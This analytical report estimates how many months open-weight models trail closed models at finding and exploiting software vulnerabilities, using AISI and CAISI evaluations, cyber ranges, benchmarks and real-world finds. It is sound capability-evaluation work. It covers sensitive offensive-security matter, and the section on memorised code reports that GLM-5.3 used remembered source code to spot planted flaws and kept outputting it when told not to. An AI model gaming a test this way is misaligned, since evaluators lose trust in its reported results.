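GLM-5.2's results support a lag of at least four months. The lag may be longer for some slightly lower scores, between those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was also the first open-weight model to reach these scores, and closed models may have passed some of them before February. The match is less certain on the hardest tasks. AISI found that it held at all four difficulty levels, but eight tasks are too few to show a small difference between two models.

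AISI got the same matches when it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks. This check matters because the token limit could have held back open-weight models, since GLM 5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation in Provos's harness. AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models and thinks the set-up slightly underestimates them. The underestimate may be larger than AISI thinks, because a better harness helped GLM 5.1 far more than GPT-5.5 in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test.

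### Longer attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
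|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None given; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 got further through the network than V4-Pro, even though it was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at cyber tasks.

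AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. It may have lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Only a lack of security skill would be relevant to vulnerability discovery.

Open-weight models were much cheaper at the same level of performance. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models on other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

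AISI compares models using the same number of tokens. If the comparison used equal spending instead, the lag could be shorter on tasks a model can retry until it succeeds. One cyber range run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, enough for about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19 each. The extra runs would help only if V4-Pro had some chance of completing the step where it usually fails.

### Kimi K3 against the closed models of 2026

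AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026 those two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen.

Kimi K3 provided an early test of how quickly open-weight models could follow closed ones. Moonshot AI released it as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model one of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code they choose.

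*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. The exact ExploitBench averages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
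| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, and the lag would depend heavily on the capability level chosen. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos on 7 April. If the level is completing this network at least once in ten attempts, the lag from that date to 27 July is only about three and a half months.

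Open-weight models had not matched closed models on reliable completion, so no lag could be calculated. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. An open-weight model succeeded in one of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. No lag could be calculated for arbitrary code execution either, because neither open-weight model had achieved it.

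CAISI also places models on a single scale of cyber ability, on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. For example, a model that solves 20% of a set of tasks has odds of 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 4 and solve about 71%. CAISI can use the scale to compare models that took different tests. But it placed Kimi K3 using only ExploitBench, so that model's position is less certain than the others' and reflects only its skill at exploit development.

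The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did poorly because Moonshot had trained it on the output of Claude models (distillation). Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so such training data would contain little about exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling a Claude model, but the link to Kimi K3's cyber scores is speculation. The explanation also can't apply to Chinese models in general, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the best closed models on cyber tasks than overall. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

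### Epoch AI's two indexes

Epoch AI found a shorter lag in general ability than in cyber skills, the opposite of CAISI's finding. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. The general lag therefore did not shrink while AISI's cyber estimate fell.

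The Cyber ECI applies the same approach to security benchmarks alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses this index and finds that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend on this index. That lead compares Mythos with the expected progress of the best models, so it is not the lag between Mythos and open-weight models. The trend would have reached Mythos's April 2026 score in about November 2026. If open-weight models kept following the trend four to seven months behind, they would match Mythos between March and June 2027, or 11 to 14 months after its release.

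Accounting for the uncertainty in the seven-month figure would widen the range further. The calculation also assumes that open-weight models can't jump ahead of the trend as Mythos did.

### GLM-5.3's results

GLM-5.3 may already have made such a jump in exploit development. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos in 56 (14%) (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. Z.ai planned to release the weights in late August, so the lag on this measure is four to five months.

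Anthropic had some reason to stress GLM-5.3's capabilities, because it was warning about the release of such models. But the result is more believable because Anthropic was also admitting that a free model had nearly matched the one it restricts to selected partners.

The result does not show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models that AISI and CAISI compared with Kimi K3. Those models achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the 41 flaws, while Mythos succeeded in only 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test. The institutes may have tested stronger models, allowed more computing or counted success differently. In any case, success rates from the two tests are not directly comparable.

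GLM-5.3 also achieved full control of a program's execution on 4 of 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 did so on none. GLM-5.3 therefore surpassed the best closed models of February on this skill, though four successes are too few to estimate the gap more than roughly.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes the improvement to further training after the base model was complete. If that is right, a developer can greatly improve an existing model's cyber skills in about two months, and the lag can fall quickly between one release and the next.

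Other evaluators estimated a longer lag for the same model. According to Lbath and colleagues, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months. If Epoch AI counted back from August, its estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, which predate Mythos.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular compares this with a progression it had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Counting from GPT-5.2 gives a lag of about eight months, but Irregular did not say that the two models scored equally.

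These estimates for one model range from four to about eight months, which is as wide as the spread among most studies of different models. The choice of test therefore affects the estimate at least as much as the choice of open-weight model.

Closed models have since solved a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this range as having stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on this range by 1 December, so the lag at this level is still unknown.

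### One curve shifted onto another

Lbath and colleagues pooled twelve security benchmarks instead of matching individual models. They kept only the scores that set a new record for closed or open-weight models since 2024, which left 104. They then fitted parallel lines to the scores over time. The fit can be written as

score = a + s × (t − d × w),

where t is the model's release date in months and s is the average improvement per month. The value of a differs for each benchmark, because some are harder than others. For closed models w is 0, and for open-weight models it is 1, so d is the number of months by which the open-weight line has to move to lie on the closed one. If scores rose by 3 points a month, for example, and open-weight models released at the same time scored 24 points lower, d would be 8 months.

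Lbath and colleagues estimated the lag at 7.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 10.0 months. They got the interval by bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

Pooling makes the result depend less on one unusual benchmark or model. But the fit assumes that open-weight and closed models improve at the same rate and that the lag stays constant, so it can't detect a shrinking lag. If AISI is right that the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, an average since 2024 should be longer than the current lag, so the two estimates are compatible even before allowing for their uncertainty.

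### Levels of autonomy and correctness

The survey also dates the first time that any system reached each of its autonomy levels on real software. Open-weight systems have got as far as A4 in discovery, which means searching a given target without help. The only higher level is A5, at which the system also chooses its own targets. The survey combines each of these with one of four levels of correctness:

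- C0: most results are wrong, so the achievement doesn't count.
- C1: most results are right.
- C2: results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if no rate for experts is known.
- C3: results meet the C2 standard in code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years.

Open-weight systems reached A4 at C1 in April 2026, 9.9 months after the first system of any kind. They reached A4 at C2 in October, 13.7 months after the first. Both figures depend on a few sources. Without the earliest source for A4 at C1, for instance, the lag would be 7.8 months instead of 9.9.

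Lbath and colleagues call these delays upper limits because an open-weight model may have had the ability before anyone documented it. That is likely, but the first closed system could also have had the ability earlier than documented, which would make the lag longer.

No open-weight system had reached C3 by 7 November 2026. Mythos Preview had reached it in May, so the lag at that level was about six months and still growing.

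Correctness doesn't account for missed flaws, so these levels would not show the gap in Semgrep's August test, where open-weight models were about as accurate as closed models but found fewer flaws than the best closed ones.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Few of the benchmarks require a model to find a flaw by reading ordinary source code. Epoch AI's descriptions of the main benchmarks in its cyber index make this clear:

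| Benchmark | What the model starts with | What it has to do | Does it have to find the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of one of 1,507 past vulnerabilities | Crash the program | No |
| ExploitBench | A description of one of 41 flaws in V8 | Build an exploit, with credit for partial progress | No |
| ExploitGym | A description of one of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | Run code on the target | No |
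| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | A web application, without its source code | Find and exploit a flaw | Yes, by probing the application |
| SCONE-Bench | The code of a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) | Find and exploit a flaw | Yes |
| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated network | Complete a 32-step attack | Yes, but the route was planted |

SCONE-Bench comes closest to discovery in source code, but it is saturated, meaning that the best models now score too highly for it to distinguish between them. Mythos Preview exploited every SCONE-Bench vulnerability that Anthropic tested it on. Epoch AI also considers CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so even a perfect model couldn't score 100%.

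Mythos Preview looked little better than GPT-5.5 on several saturated benchmarks in the spring, until newer tests such as ExploitBench showed a large gap. Saturation can also hide a gap between closed and open-weight models. If both score near the maximum, the dates they reached that level still give a valid lag for it, but not for harder tasks, where the closed model may be far ahead.

A private Anthropic test based on OSS-Fuzz projects was the closest thing Epoch AI knew of in June 2026 to an unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Models have to find a flaw and exploit it, and causing a crash is the lowest level of success. Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 61.5% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Mythos 5 in 80%. These scores leave some room for improvement, but Epoch AI gives results only for Claude models.

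Semgrep's August test partly fills this gap, since even its best model missed most of the known flaws. Kimi K3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7, which Provos had already used by 29 April. If Kimi K3's weights came out on schedule in late July, the lag was at least three months. The test directly measures how well models find flaws, though it covers only access-control flaws.

Another weakness of any such benchmark built from open-source code is that the model may remember the code. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source projects and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory. A model that remembers the original version can compare it with the altered one and spot the planted flaw, even without internet access. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output remembered code even when Irregular told it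 not to.

Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so memory could make the measured lag either longer or shorter. When a model searches for a real zero-day, the version it remembers usually already contains the flaw, and there is no clean copy to compare with the flawed code.

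## What lag the discoveries imply, and why it differs from benchmark estimates

Real-world discoveries imply a capability lag of anywhere from under three months to about 17.5 months, depending on which dates one compares. Benchmark studies estimate four to eight months. Much of the difference comes from who searched for vulnerabilities, when they searched and how much they spent.

### Between first finds

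Google announced Big Sleep's SQLite find in early November 2024. About 17 and a half months later, on 22 April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), which reports Kimi K2.5's finds in Chrome. These are the earliest well-confirmed counterpart from an open-weight model. Provos announced GLM 5.1's find a week later, on 29 April. Dating that find from APNIC's August copy of the announcement would wrongly give a lag of 21 months.

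The lag of seventeen and a half months is best read as an upper limit. It would be shorter if an open-weight model had made an earlier discovery, and the firmware system of November 2025 would cut it to about a year if the flaws it found were new. An earlier discovery by a closed model would lengthen the lag, but probably not by much. Team Atlanta's system had found a less serious SQLite flaw earlier in 2024.

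These discoveries also differ in how much help the AI models had from people. Lbath and colleagues reduce this problem by dating the first system to reach each level of autonomy and accuracy on real software. The delays in the first two rows are the differences between the months in their list.

| What the system did | First system of any kind | First open-weight system | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
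| Carried out steps that people specified | January 2024 | July 2024 | 6 months |
| Planned its own search, with some human help | October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 months |
| Searched without help, most results right | June 2025 | April 2026 | 9.9 months |
| Searched without help, as accurate as an expert | August 2025 | October 2026 | 13.7 months |

Each date depends on very few sources. The August 2025 date comes from a study of Android apps, and without it the delay in the last row would fall from 13.7 months to 5.0. The June 2025 date comes from XBOW, which had reported flaws to organisations on HackerOne. Those organisations judged 72% of 886 resolved reports to be genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. The 9.9-month delay runs from XBOW's reports to the flaws Kimi found in Chrome, and the two sets of flaws are not equally hard to find.

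Without the Kimi paper, the same delay would grow to 15.9 months. That seems too long, because Provos reported an unaided GLM 5.1 search only a week later. His find doesn't meet the survey's standard, since one find doesn't show how often the model is right.

### Between model releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Provos had used GLM 5.1 by 29 April, so the two releases were at most 83 days apart, or about two months if GLM 5.1 came out at the beginning of April. Both models found new flaws when Provos ran them in his IronCurtain harness, but they searched different projects, and Provos had to help Opus 4.6 fully reproduce the flaw it found.

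The true lag could be longer, because nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 was the first closed model that could find a new flaw in IronCurtain. If Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could have done it, the lag would be about five months.

The 83-day and 17.5-month intervals come from the same public record but measure different things. The longer one ends when somebody tried an open-weight model, succeeded and published, so it includes every month in which nobody with a suitable harness tried. The 83-day interval excludes those delays and depends only on whether each model found at least one new flaw. Two models can both meet that standard even if one would find ten times as many flaws as the other.

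Giving Big Sleep's original task to open-weight models from 2025 would test how much of the longer interval was waiting. If DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, found the flaw from the same starting point, the lag on that task would be a few months at most, and the rest of the 17 and a half months would have little to do with the models.

Benchmarks avoid the waiting because an evaluator gives every model the same tasks. They also grade performance instead of recording a single success. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 after four months, but it published no score for GLM-5.1. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the 83-day figure, since GLM-5.1 could have found a flaw even if it was somewhat weaker than Opus 4.6.

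### Ten times the budget

Far more money has gone into searches with closed models. Epoch AI mentions Glasswing credits of up to $100 million, which would pay for about 670,000 investigations at the roughly $150 each that Provos spent with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may cost more to run, but the credits would still cover vastly more investigations than the five Provos ran with GLM 5.1.

To isolate the effect of budget, suppose that a closed and an open-weight model come out on the same day and are equally good. Each investigation costs $100 and has a 2% chance of finding a new flaw that maintainers confirm. The team with the closed model has ten times the budget.

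| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per month | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Investigations per month | 100 | 10 |
| Expected finds in ten months | 20 | 2 |
| Average wait for the first find | Half a month | 5 months |

The true lag in this example is zero, but the first finds are 4.5 months apart on average, which is within the range of lags that benchmarks estimate for real models. The open-weight team also has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of finding nothing in ten months, in which case an observer might conclude that open-weight models can't find vulnerabilities.

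In general, if c is the cost of an investigation, p is its chance of success, and B_closed and B_open are the two teams' monthly spending, the average gap between first finds is

(c / p) × (1 / B_open − 1 / B_closed).

Halving p, the chance of success, doubles the gap. If p were 1%, the first finds would be nine months apart. Unequal budgets therefore make open-weight models look further behind on hard bugs than on easy ones, even when the models are identical.

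Equal success per dollar is a realistic assumption for at least one pair of models. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran models on the Conduit codebase, GLM 5.1 cost $0.99 per confirmed vulnerability and Opus 4.6 cost $1.01. These figures combine actual charges with estimates from list prices, so the comparison is approximate.

The example assumes that there is always new code to search. On a single codebase, extra spending soon yields fewer new flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each configuration twice, and an average run found 68% to 91% of the total flaws that its model found across both runs. Doubling the spending on Conduit therefore raised the number of flaws found by only about 10% to 47%. A tenfold budget comes closest to finding ten times as many flaws when it pays for searches of many projects, as Glasswing's credits did.

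Token budgets also affect benchmark results. The Decoder describes a study by the AI safety group Lyptus Research that measured how long the security tasks models could complete would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, an increase of about 1.8 doublings. The best models' task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from using five times the tokens matched about ten months of progress.

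Lyptus estimated that open-weight models are 5.7 months behind closed models. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did, giving them five times as many tokens would more than close that gap, and some are cheap enough to make this practical. However, the study covers offensive security in general, so its results may not apply to finding flaws in source code.

### Biases in the record of finds

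Subsidised access to closed models makes the lag look longer, for the reason given in the budget example, and so does researchers' preference for the strongest model. Every AIxCC finalist searched with closed models, so the competition couldn't have produced an early find by an open-weight model, however good those models were. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that many prominent studies of AI and zero-days also concentrate on the leading models.

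Refusals can make the lag look shorter. Closed models decline some security work, which gives researchers a reason to switch to open-weight models and may lead to earlier first finds by those models. In the text that APNIC republished, Provos says that Opus 4.7 refused part of his work on the severity of a flaw that GLM 5.1 had already found. But he was asking Opus 4.7 to build an attack, and refusals probably affect discovery less than exploit development. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, also occasionally refused a task.

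Disclosure delay can make the lag look shorter or longer than it is. The Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates reports between researchers and software makers, publishes the date of each report and each release. In a sample of fixed cases, Lbath and colleagues found a median of 96 to 119 days between the two in every year since 2016. Chrome took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder. Two flaws reported on the same day could become public two to three months apart. The lag would look shorter if the slower one came from a closed model, and longer if it came from an open-weight model.

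The lag also depends on what counts as publication. Google announced Big Sleep's find after SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw, whereas Provos announced GLM 5.1's find while he was still working with the maintainers. Requiring a public fix for both finds would exclude GLM 5.1's for now.

Missing model names probably make the lag look longer. In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4% to 2.8% of CVE records named an AI system as the finder. The 17-and-a-half-month interval would be shorter if an open-weight model had made a find in 2025 without being named. It would be longer if a closed model had done so before Big Sleep's find, but the developers of closed models had good reason to announce such a find.

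Attackers may also find flaws early with open-weight models and keep them secret, which would make the lag look longer than it is. They may know of a flaw well before the public does. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

The order in which models search also makes the lag look longer. Closed models often search important code first and remove the easier bugs, so the bugs left for open-weight models are harder to find. This is a serious problem on a project such as curl, where even Mythos found little after earlier tools had searched the code.

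Across software as a whole, old bugs don't seem to be running out. In code that Lbath and colleagues could date, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. An open-weight model searching a less popular target should still have plenty of bugs to find.

Finally, harnesses have improved, which makes the lag look shorter in comparisons between an old closed-model find and a recent open-weight one. Big Sleep's agent had a fairly simple set of tools in 2024. Kimi K2.5's Chrome finds came from AgentFlow, a system that redesigns its own harness using feedback from its attempts. GLM 5.1 worked in a harness that Provos had already improved with Claude.

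The harness can greatly affect how many vulnerabilities a model finds. In *ChainAgent* (2026), a study of PHP web applications, a specialised harness found 136 real vulnerabilities with DeepSeek V4 Flash, while Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, found 58 with the same model.

On Conduit, GLM 5.1 gained much more from a better harness than GPT-5.5 did. DeepSec's detailed instructions raised the number of vulnerabilities GLM 5.1 found per run from 30.5 to 71.5, or from 38% of GPT-5.5's total to 83%.

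Part of that improvement came from more searching rather than a better harness. GLM 5.1's cost rose from about $13 to $71 per run, and its share of false or unconfirmed reports rose from 13% to 28%.

### Counting finds instead of dating the first one

Counting the flaws that models find in the same code is more informative than dating one success, and the count doesn't depend on how long it took somebody to try. On Conduit, GLM 5.1 found 71.5 vulnerabilities per run and Opus 4.6 found 65.0. Results varied considerably between runs, so the difference is too small to put GLM 5.1 ahead. But the counts support the idea that an open-weight model had caught up with Opus 4.6 on this kind of search within 83 days.

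GPT-5.5 came out in April and found 86.5. Kimi K3, whose weights were due by late July, came close with 83.0, and GLM-5.3 easily passed GPT-5.5 in August with 121.0. That gives a lag of three to four months, at or just below the bottom of the benchmark range. This is the most useful estimate from real code so far, because the models searched the same files for flaws that weren't public.

GLM-5.3 also found more vulnerabilities than any closed model in the test. The best closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 105.5. Among the tested models, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was the first to reach 121, but the test did not include Mythos or GPT-6 Astra.

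The gap between models varies by codebase, so a lag measured on one shouldn't be applied to all software. In Semgrep's August test on access-control flaws, GLM 5.3 found less than a third as many flaws as Claude Opus 5, although it beat Opus 5 by more than half on Conduit. Galea Curmi and Wilde also tried four models on 21 C and C++ files, each with a known vulnerability that they didn't describe to the models. With the basic harness, GPT-5.5 found 14 and GLM 5.1 found 8. GLM 5.1 was therefore much closer to GPT-5.5 on Conduit than on C and C++ code, where most famous memory flaws occur.

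Counts also reward models that report a lot. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much this matters:

| Version | Vulnerabilities per run | False or unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0423 | 69.0 | 26.3% |
| 0813 | 50.0 | 5.5% |

The labels on the two versions of DeepSeek's model suggest that they were released in April and August. The August version found fewer vulnerabilities but was much more accurate, so the date on which DeepSeek caught up with a given closed model depends on whether one compares the number of finds or their accuracy.

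### Severity and difficulty

Counting only serious flaws doesn't solve the problem. GLM-5.3 found 57.0 critical or high-severity flaws per run on Conduit and GPT-5.5 found 54.0, which gives the same lag of about four months. But models assigned these severity ratings, and maintainers' feedback suggested the ratings were usually too high.

Severity is also a poor measure of a model's skill, because a simple mistake in an exposed part of a program can be severe, while a very subtle one may do little harm. In the CVE catalogue, records that name an AI system are about as likely to be rated high or critical as other records from the same organisations.

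Difficulty is the better measure in principle, because the definition of the lag requires both models to reach the same level. But difficulty is hard to measure. A bug's age is one possible guide, and the flaw GLM 5.1 found had survived for 18 years. However, a bug can survive simply because few people looked at the code. Lbath and colleagues could also date the code for only 2% to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel.

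Recording how many capable searchers miss a bug would be more informative. Some of the 38 Conduit flaws that only one model found must have been hard to find, but others may have been found by luck, and only repeated runs could show which were which.

The limited evidence suggests that the lag grows as tasks get harder. Mythos has reached expert accuracy on heavily examined code, which no open-weight model had done by 7 November. Open-weight models also rarely succeeded on the long browser-engine tasks in *SEC-bench Pro*. These results probably reflect a real difference between the models, but on live software, Mythos's much larger budget could explain some of the apparent difference on hard bugs.

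### Tests on vulnerabilities that are not yet public

A fairer test would use real flaws whose details no model could have looked up. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) built five private test environments for this purpose. Four contain flaws the researchers had investigated, and the fifth is a protocol variant they constructed. Some of the flaws were still unpatched, and the researchers had reported them only to the maintainers.

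Each environment has separate tasks for attacking and repairing the same flaw. An agent has up to three hours per task, and some versions include a hint about where to look in the source code. The researchers wrote and reviewed fixed tests that score each result from 0 to 1. A repair must also leave the program working. No language model decides the score, which avoids one source of doubt present in tests such as *Will It Mythos?*

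The average attack scores of four of the seven systems were:

| Model | Type | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.600 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 0.593 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.133 |

GLM-5.3 scored almost as high as Opus 5, and both open-weight models scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. But five environments are too few to rank models, and the systems used different harnesses. The scores also measure exploit development, not vulnerability discovery, so they can't be combined with the estimates from real-world discoveries.

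The design is more useful than the scores. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 of 209 publicly disclosed flaws, or 96%. Scores on the private flaws were much lower, which could mean that public benchmarks overstate what models can do, but Heldt and colleagues warn that the private tasks also differ in difficulty, scoring and the systems tested. A model may also have seen a program's code in training, so keeping a flaw secret doesn't rule out help from memory.

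With a few changes, the same method could measure the discovery lag. Researchers who had privately reported a set of flaws could give each model the whole program, without a hint, and check whether it produced an input that triggered any of the flaws. They would need to test several generations of closed and open-weight models, give each model the same budget, and repeat the runs. The flaws should come from people or older tools, not from a model being tested.

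Researchers would have to test the closed models before the fixes became public, which may leave only a few months. Open-weight models are easier to retest because a saved copy doesn't change. Even after disclosure, researchers could run an older copy offline and know that it had no access to the advisory.
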